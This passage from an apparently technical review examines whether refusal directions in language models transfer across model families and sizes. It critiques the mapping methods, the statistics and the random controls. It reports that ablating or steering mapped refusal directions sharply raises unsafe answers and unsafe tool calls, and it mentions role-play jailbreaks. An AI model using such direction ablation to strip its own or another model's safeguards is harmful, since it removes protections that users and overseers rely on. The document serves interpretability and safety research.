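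A flexible map can do this because it can send very different directions to nearly the same place. For example, the map with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1) sends (1, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0.1). The inputs are at right angles, but the outputs are only about 6 degrees apart. If the target's refusal direction is (1, 0), almost any source direction will appear to match it.

A rotation rules this out because it preserves every angle. Bosco and Srinivasan repeated the removal test with rotations. In Falcon-Mamba, unsafe answers rose from 10.5 to 44.0 per cent with Llama as the source and to 45.0 per cent with Mistral, while random directions left them at 9.0 and 9.5 per cent. In Zamba2, removing the rotated direction at one type of component raised unsafe answers from 8.9 to 93.3 per cent, compared with 22.8 per cent for a random direction. Removing it at the other type raised them only to 16.7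 per cent, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

But a rotation can still have agreement built into it. In 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million free numbers, half as many as an unrestricted map. Suppose harmful prompts shift the activations by $+r_A$ in model A and $+r_B$ in model B, harmless prompts shift them by $-r_A$ and $-r_B$, and nothing else in the two models corresponds. With $n$ prompts, the matrix that determines the rotation is roughly

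$$X^{\top}Y \approx n\, r_A r_B^{\top},$$

and the best rotation carries $r_A$ to $r_B$. Bosco and Srinivasan's fitting data contained this contrast, so their cosine of 0.998 between the rotated direction and Falcon-Mamba's own could arise even if the models shared nothing else. At that cosine, removing the rotated direction is almost the same experiment as removing the model's own direction.

The high cosine also depended on rescaling every coordinate before fitting. Without that step, removing the rotated direction barely changed the model's behaviour. Rescaling stretches some axes relative to others, so the full operation isn't a pure rotation of the original spaces.

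Another test held out one of eight categories of request at a time. The rotated probe's accuracy tracked that of the target's own probe, with a correlation of 0.99, and both were least accurate on requests involving discrimination. This result does not rule out a map that merely found the target's own direction, although Bosco and Srinivasan argue that such a map would not reproduce which categories are hard. It would turn the source's probe into a near copy of the target's, and a copy would fail on the same categories.

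Their test with few labels is more convincing. They used between 4 and 64 labelled prompts either to compute the target's own difference in means or to fit a map from a source model with plenty of labels. For every number of prompts tested, the mapped direction was better at detecting a category of harm missing from those prompts. With false alarms held at 5 per cent, it caught 74.2 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8 per cent for the target's own direction. If the map only recovered the labels in the fitting prompts, it is not obvious why it would do better on a new category. Part of the gain could still come from the fitting method, since a difference in means is a noisy estimate with so few prompts.

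### From small models to large ones

Maps between two sizes of one family avoid some of these problems, because the models usually share a tokenizer and similar training data. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, mapped refusal directions between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They fitted an affine map, which is a linear map plus a fixed offset:

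$$h_{\text{large}} \approx A\,h_{\text{small}} + p.$$

They fitted the map on ten million tokens of general text for base models, and added conversations for chat models. The contrast between harmful and harmless requests therefore influenced the fit much less than in Bosco and Srinivasan's experiment. They computed each refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, mapped it to the other model, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers to harmful requests. The mapped direction worked about as well as the receiving model's own direction, whether it came from a smaller or a larger model.

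However, each point on their curves averages only 15 answers. If half the answers in each of two conditions are harmful, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 36 percentage points, so a direction could lose much of its effect without the test detecting it. The refusal test also did not include a random direction, mapped in the same way, as a control. Bello and colleagues also map a direction $v$ to $Av + p$, but the offset $p$ should cancel because a direction is the difference between two activations. Including $p$ adds the same vector to every mapped direction, whether or not that direction is related to refusal.

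Bello and colleagues' other evidence for a linear relation shows how flexible maps can mislead. They fitted one model's 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features as linear combinations of the 3,584 columns of the other model's feature matrix, and took an error of about 114 as evidence of a close match. If every feature has length 1, as is common, the matrix of fitted features has a norm of 128. A fit to unrelated features would then account for 3584/16384, or 22 per cent, of the squared norm by chance and leave an error of about 113. They found much larger errors for random matrices, but that comparison is fair only if those matrices had the same norm.

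Bello and colleagues also describe work by Oozeer and others, who mostly used a nonlinear autoencoder to map between models. They report that Oozeer's group trained the map on the same data that defined the steering vectors, and got mixed or negative results with affine maps. Training on that data makes it easier for the map to learn the contrast being tested, so a success would be weaker evidence of correspondence between the models than a success with a map fitted on general text.

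Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, fitted their maps only on harmless inputs. They studied unsafe tool calls, where a model takes a harmful action through software, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. A model can refuse in words and still make the call, so their direction is related to refusal but not identical to it. The table gives the change in the unsafe-call rate after adding a direction to the larger model:

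| Smaller and larger model | Mapped direction | Larger model's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | +76.0 points | +0.9 points |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | +3.6 points | +7.4 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | +27.5 points | +76.8 points |

Bonás and colleagues chose the strength of each intervention separately, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Random directions changed the rates by at most 1.6 points, but in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a direction computed from randomly shuffled labels raised unsafe calls by 46.5 points, more than the mapped direction did. Directions from shuffled labels tend to lie where activations vary most, which random directions mostly miss. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the map carried anything specific to unsafe behaviour in Llama. The result also suggests that the random controls in other transfer studies may be too weak.

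### Differences in how models refuse

A successful transfer doesn't show that two models share a mechanism, because their earlier layers could produce the same direction in different ways before later layers respond to it. The best place to measure also differs between models. Arditi and colleagues selected a layer and token position separately for each model. Probes for unsafe tool calls worked best halfway through the 14-billion-parameter Ministral but almost at the end of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Such choices can be unreliable, though. Bonás and colleagues had only two unsafe responses for comparing layers in the smaller Qwen model.

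How much the refusal direction changes from layer to layer also varies between models. An individual researcher measured this in several small models and published the results as online notes. In Qwen-1.8B-Chat, the directions in the later layers are very similar to one another. In Llama-3.2-1B, according to *Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct*, only nearby layers have similar directions, and the cosine similarity falls quickly as the layers get farther apart.

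One simple explanation is that models build up the refusal signal in the residual stream differently. If one early layer adds the whole signal and later layers don't change it, the direction stays the same and the cosine between those layers is 1. If every layer instead adds a piece of equal length at right angles to the earlier ones, the direction after 4 layers has a cosine of only 0.5 with the direction after 16. In both cases, the model could still use a single direction at each layer.

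*Refusal Structure Across Models* also reports that the effect of removing a single direction varies widely between models. Peak compliance was roughly 80 to 96 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen-1.8B, Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but about 39 per cent for Phi-3-mini, 21 per cent for Llama-3.2-1B and 15 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because the small Qwen and Gemma models scored in the same high range as Llama-3.1-8B. Weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts cannot explain it either, since the two were more than six standard deviations apart in several layers of Llama-3.2-1B.

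The researcher concludes that refusal in the smaller Llama models occupies a low-rank subspace. But a refusal signal that is one-dimensional at every layer would give the same result if its direction changed between layers, because a direction taken from one layer would miss much of the signal at other layers. The scores come from a language model judging about 100 answers, so small differences between models mean little.

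The geometry of refusing harmful requests seems more consistent across model families than that of over-refusal, the mistaken refusal of harmless requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports that the best single direction captured between 73.5 and 79.7 per cent of the set of harmful-request refusal directions in each of three models. For over-refusal, the share was 32.8 points lower in Llama but only 4.3 and 6.2 points lower in the other two. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.90 in Gemma 3 and 0.67 in Llama.

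Interventions can also have opposite effects in models whose refusal directions appear to correspond. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character. Bosco and Srinivasan tried to counter these by amplifying refusal and suppressing a separate direction for the character. This cut attack success from 81.5 to 17.5 per cent in Falcon-Mamba, but raised it from 19.0 to 57.0 per cent in RWKV-6 and from 0.0 to 8.3 per cent in Zamba2. Poor calibration may explain some of this, but the result is hard to explain if the models share one mechanism that differs only by a rotation.

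*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* finds that, in four open-weight models, 28 to 48 per cent of the components before the steered layer were enough to reproduce 88 to 101 per cent of the steering effect. Refusal is therefore concentrated to a broadly similar degree in these models, but the selected components may do different jobs in each. Researchers could check this by tracing circuits, as *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) does for models under refusal steering.

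Different methods of estimating a refusal direction can produce differences as large as those between model families. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies refusal in models that decline factual questions they can't answer. It used six methods to estimate a refusal direction for the same model. The results fell into two groups, with cosines of only 0.09 to 0.27 between directions from different groups. If each family were measured with a different method, this gap could be mistaken for a difference between the families.

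### Reasoning models

In models that write out their reasoning, the decision to refuse can depend on the written text as well as the activations. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested this on 100 harmful requests that the models normally refused. Keeping the written reasoning fixed partly counteracted steering of the activations, which worked better when the reasoning could change too. Reasoning written under steering also affected the answer after the steering had stopped. In these models, two activation directions could match perfectly and still have different effects because the written reasoning differed.

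*Refusal Steering* (2025) examines Qwen3-Next-80B, a reasoning model that refuses some politically sensitive questions. The correlation between refusal and activations along the paper's steering vector peaked at 0.835, deep in the network. The vector's coordinates shrink gradually when sorted by size, and the paper concludes from this that refusal is spread over many dimensions instead of lying along one. That doesn't follow, because a single direction can have thousands of nonzero coordinates.

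### Do models converge on the same representations?

In 2024, Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when they differ in architecture or learn from different kinds of data. If the hypothesis is correct, similar refusal directions in different model families might be an example of this convergence.

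Later tests have weakened the evidence for convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity measures are biased towards large models. CKA is inflated in wide models by an amount that grows roughly as $d/n$, where $d$ is the width and $n$ the number of inputs. Researchers also often report the most similar pair of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score, since two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs and two 80-layer models have 6,400.

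Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which inputs were paired and repeating the whole search. After this correction, most of the growth in global similarity with model size disappeared. Inputs still had similar nearest neighbours across models, though the distances between inputs did not match. The neighbour overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours counted and $n$ is the number of inputs, so it does not depend on model width.

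Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the maximum over layers can itself remove a global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

The hypothesis fits the results for harmfulness better than those for refusal. All these models learn to predict text about crime and injury, so we might expect harmful requests to have similar representations within each model. A probe for harm could then transfer even to a model that seldom refuses. But whether a model refuses, and the layer and token where the refusal is computed, dep
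end on developers' choices in alignment training. Convergence in pretraining doesn't predict that those choices will produce the same mechanism.

If models share only their nearest neighbours, as one version of the hypothesis holds, no rotation should fit their whole spaces well, because a rotation preserves all distances. Bosco and Srinivasan's success with a rotation doesn't settle whether that version is true, because they tested the rotation on the contrast between harmful and harmless requests that was already in the fitting data. The hypothesis also predicts closer agreement between more capable models, but the transfer experiments used too few models, which differed in too many other ways, to test that.
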